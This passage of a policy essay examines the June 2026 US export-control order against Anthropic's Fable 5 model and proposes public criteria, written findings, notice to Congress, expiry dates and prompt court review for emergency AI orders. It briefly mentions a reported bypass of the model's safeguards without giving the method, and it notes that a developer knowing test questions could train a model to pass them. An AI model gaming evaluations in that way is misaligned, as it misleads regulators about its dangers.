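Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an export reaching certain foreign military intelligence users. Commerce often sends these notices, known as "is informed" letters, to companies that sell chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of Lutnick's letter unprecedented.

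It is doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A user in Canada sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, in an analysis published by Mondaq, cite three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

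The government could reply that access to a model might be as valuable as the technology itself, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to giving a foreigner in the United States the compiled version of a program, which does not count as an export even though an engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably does not make access to a model an export.

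Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible at first sight, but points out that it sets no standard for when the government should switch a model off. Export law is also a poor substitute for a fitness test. In the running example of a developer whose May model can hack other people's software, a similar letter could stop the developer's foreign employees from using the model, but not its American ones.

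Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that the order went beyond the powers Congress had granted, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the controls in court, so whether the order went beyond those powers remains an open question.

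### A voluntary system with a threat behind it

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company first gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this arrangement to become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026). The administration had cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

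No law had required OpenAI to wait. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary in name only, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Some critics on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June executive order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

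For 18 days Anthropic needed a licence, in the ordinary legal sense, to serve foreign users, while OpenAI did not. But the difference matters little to a company that expects an order within a day if it refuses a request. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, encouraged that expectation at a congressional hearing in July, when he said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

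The White House said it had met the order's 1 August deadline for a voluntary framework, but did not publish the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes models whose weights anyone can download. During the government's 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, so the framework applies to some internal use as well as release.

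Officials showed the framework to selected companies on 4 August but did not let them photograph it. One person familiar with the process told Axios that the definition amounted to trusting developers to know when they had made a new frontier model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that smaller and open-source developers fear customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*.

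Asked about the secrecy, an official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast information just because it is unclassified. A better argument for keeping the tests secret is that a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to pass them. But this does not justify hiding who decides, which kinds of danger count or how a company can object.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of how it restricts models. In their letter, reported by MeriTalk, they warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if American ones could suddenly become unavailable after a "black-box" process.

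The government's case rests mainly on urgency. Officials believed a model already in public use was dangerous, and they had no AI law to use against it. Voluntary review also has an obvious gap, since major developers can decline to take part, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Kessler said the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and that an "is informed" letter did not require other departments to agree. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to a president having this power without published rules or outside checks.

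### RT and the six parts of the test

Britain revoked the licence of the Russian news channel RT almost as quickly, but it used a published fitness test. The Broadcasting Act 1990 requires the regulator, Ofcom, to do all it can to stop a company from keeping a broadcasting licence once Ofcom no longer considers the company "fit and proper". On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Ofcom opened 15 investigations into whether RT's coverage was impartial. It had 29 under way by 18 March, when it revoked the licence with immediate effect.

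Ofcom published its decision before finishing those investigations. It based the decision on the number of possible breaches, a previous £200,000 fine for breaking the impartiality rules and RT's funding by the Russian state. It also cited new Russian laws that in practice made independent reporting on the war a crime, and concluded that RT could not comply with the impartiality rules under these conditions. Like the FCA when it acts on a likely failure, Ofcom was judging what the licence holder would be able to do in future.

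| Part of the test | Fable 5, June 2026 | RT, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence; no standard for safeguards | "Fit and proper", in a public statute |
| Trigger | A warning from Amazon's chief executive | A series of investigations into RT's programmes |
| Strength of evidence | No published finding | Ofcom no longer satisfied that the company was fit, with published reasons |
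| Remedies | A licence requirement for all foreign users, later narrowed | Revocation, with fines and directions available for lesser breaches |
| Procedure | A day of calls, then a private letter | An investigation into fitness, then a public decision |
| Appeal | No appeal route in the letter that lifted the controls; limited court review | Judicial review in the High Court |

The Fable episode therefore had a trigger and a remedy, but most of the other parts were missing or improvised. The lack of a criterion mattered most to Anthropic. It had said at launch that people would probably find ways past some of its safeguards, but it could not have known that a narrow bypass would be enough to remove the model from the market. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick twelve questions, including whether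 Commerce had judged other models by the same standard and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

RT was an easier case in some ways. EU sanctions had already taken the channel off the air in Britain, so revocation disrupted few viewers. The evidence was programmes that anyone could have watched, whereas publishing details of a safeguard bypass might help attackers. Because Ofcom published its reasons, critics could check whether they supported the decision, which they could not do for Fable 5. But Ofcom was also under political pressure, and publishing its reasons did not prove that it had ignored that pressure.

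### Public criteria and written findings

Public criteria need not slow an urgent order, because officials can write them before an emergency. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law.

The harder task is keeping the criteria up to date. Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a scale for judging ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The scale rates each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. The first criterion would still make sense after models improve, because it compares each model with whatever else people can use at the time.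 But a government should set its own thresholds, since developers would benefit from a lenient scale.

A written finding would take little time. Officials had about a day between Jassy's warning and the letter, which was enough to write two pages on what the bypass had produced, which other models they had compared and why a narrower order would not work. They could have put sensitive details in a classified annex. In a more urgent case, the law could let an order take effect first and require the finding within 24 hours.

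The Atlantic Council would require a finding of "broad, ongoing harm". That is too strict for an emergency power, because a model that has not yet caused any harm might still be able to help someone attack a power grid. A serious and immediate risk would be a better standard. The Atlantic Council would also have CAISI write the finding and the export control bureau enforce it. This would make political retaliation harder, because officials who wanted to punish a company would first need technical staff to support them. But CAISI is underfunded, and it would need staff who could test a model at short notice, even outside working hours.

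The Commerce Department has shown that it can act openly and quickly. In November it issued an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. The rule took effect immediately, and companies had about 60 days to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Saga Has Reinvigorated Washington's China Hawks*. Writing a rule for a whole industry differs from responding to one dangerous model, but the example weakens the claim that urgent controls must be private.

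### Notice to Congress and expiry

Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, the government would send its finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours of an order. Because notice comes afterwards, it cannot delay the order. For Fable 5, the deadline would have been the Sunday evening, so members of Congress could have started with the government's evidence instead of asking basic questions about it six days after the letter.

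Notice alone gives Congress little power to change the outcome. The Center for American Progress suggests Congress might also be able to override an order, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot cancel executive decisions by its own vote. To override an order, Congress would have to pass a law, which the president could veto. Notice is more useful for making officials explain themselves to people who can investigate them later.

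An automatic expiry after 30 days would prevent an emergency order from continuing simply because nobody reviewed it, and it would not slow the first order. It would not have shortened the Fable shutdown, which ended sooner. The Atlantic Council would allow renewal only with new evidence. Officials might then have to lift an order while the danger remained, because the original evidence would not be enough to renew it, even if it was still sound. They should instead have to retest the model and explain why the danger continues.

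The promises a company makes to get an order lifted should also expire. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented Legion, points out that Lutnick can reimpose the controls on Anthropic without defined criteria, notice or a hearing. The power he reserved also has no end date.

### Courts and hearings

Courts can examine the government's evidence, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company was unlawful and violated its constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). However, an appeals court upheld a separate designation, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal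 Government And Anthropic*.

Lin's ruling came six months after the first measures against the company. The Fable controls lasted only 18 days, and Legion's case ended without a decision. A government could therefore impose a series of short orders and lift each one before a judge ruled on it. Companies that need the government's goodwill for their next release may not sue at all. The Export Control Reform Act also makes challenges harder, because it exempts most decisions from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies.

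A statute could require a court to hear a challenge within a week, let affected customers bring one and allow the judge to decide even if the government has lifted the order. The order could stay in force until the court ruled, so review would not leave the public exposed. Judges could ask whether the written finding met the published criteria and whether a narrower order would have been enough, without having to decide for themselves how dangerous a model was.

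The need for speed is a much stronger objection to a hearing before the order. If a company is about to publish the weights of a dangerous model, even an hour's delay could make the harm permanent. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the regulator has more room to compromise. It could require the company to block hacking requests at once, hold a hearing that evening and then decide whether to shut the whole model down.

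American law already allows officials to act before a hearing in an emergency, provided that one follows soon. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but objected that New York had not guaranteed him a prompt one afterwards. He could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether it was justified. An AI developer under an 18-day order could have the same problem.

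A hypothetical example shows why the later hearing matters. Suppose a shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, while a dangerous model left running would do $500 million of damage a day. Shutting the model down is worthwhile if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 20 ÷ 500, or 4 percent. A regulator that issued every order at exactly that threshold would be right to do so, but on average 24 out of 25 orders would turn out to be unnecessary. It would therefore need a quick way to identify and lift the unnecessary orders.

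Lutnick could still have sent his letter when he did, on 12 June, with all these safeguards in place except a hearing in advance. Congress would have had the written finding by 14 June, and Anthropic could have answered it at a hearing on 15 June. A court could have heard a challenge by 19 June, and the order would have lapsed on 12 July unless renewed. The need for speed is therefore a weak objection to any of these safeguards except the advance hearing.

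### Timing an emergency order

The government could run drills to measure how much the safeguards delay an order. Officials would receive evidence about a fictional dangerous model and issue an order, sometimes with a written finding and sometimes without one. If the finding added two hours, there would be little reason to omit it, but if it added two days, the law would need an exception for the most urgent cases.

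Drills would not show whether officials treat companies equally. To check that, an independent team with security clearance could repeat the reported bypass on Fable 5 and on every comparable model available on 12 June. If only Fable gave dangerous help, the government would have a much stronger case than the one it has made publicly. If several rivals gave the same help and faced no order, Anthropic would have good grounds to say that officials had singled it out.

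Regulators that already act before a hearing, such as the FAA and the FCA, could also publish how often a later hearing or court overturned their emergency orders. If one order in fifty was overturned, a brief review afterwards might be enough. If one in three was overturned, lawmakers would have a strong case for hearing the company first whenever the danger could wait a few hours.
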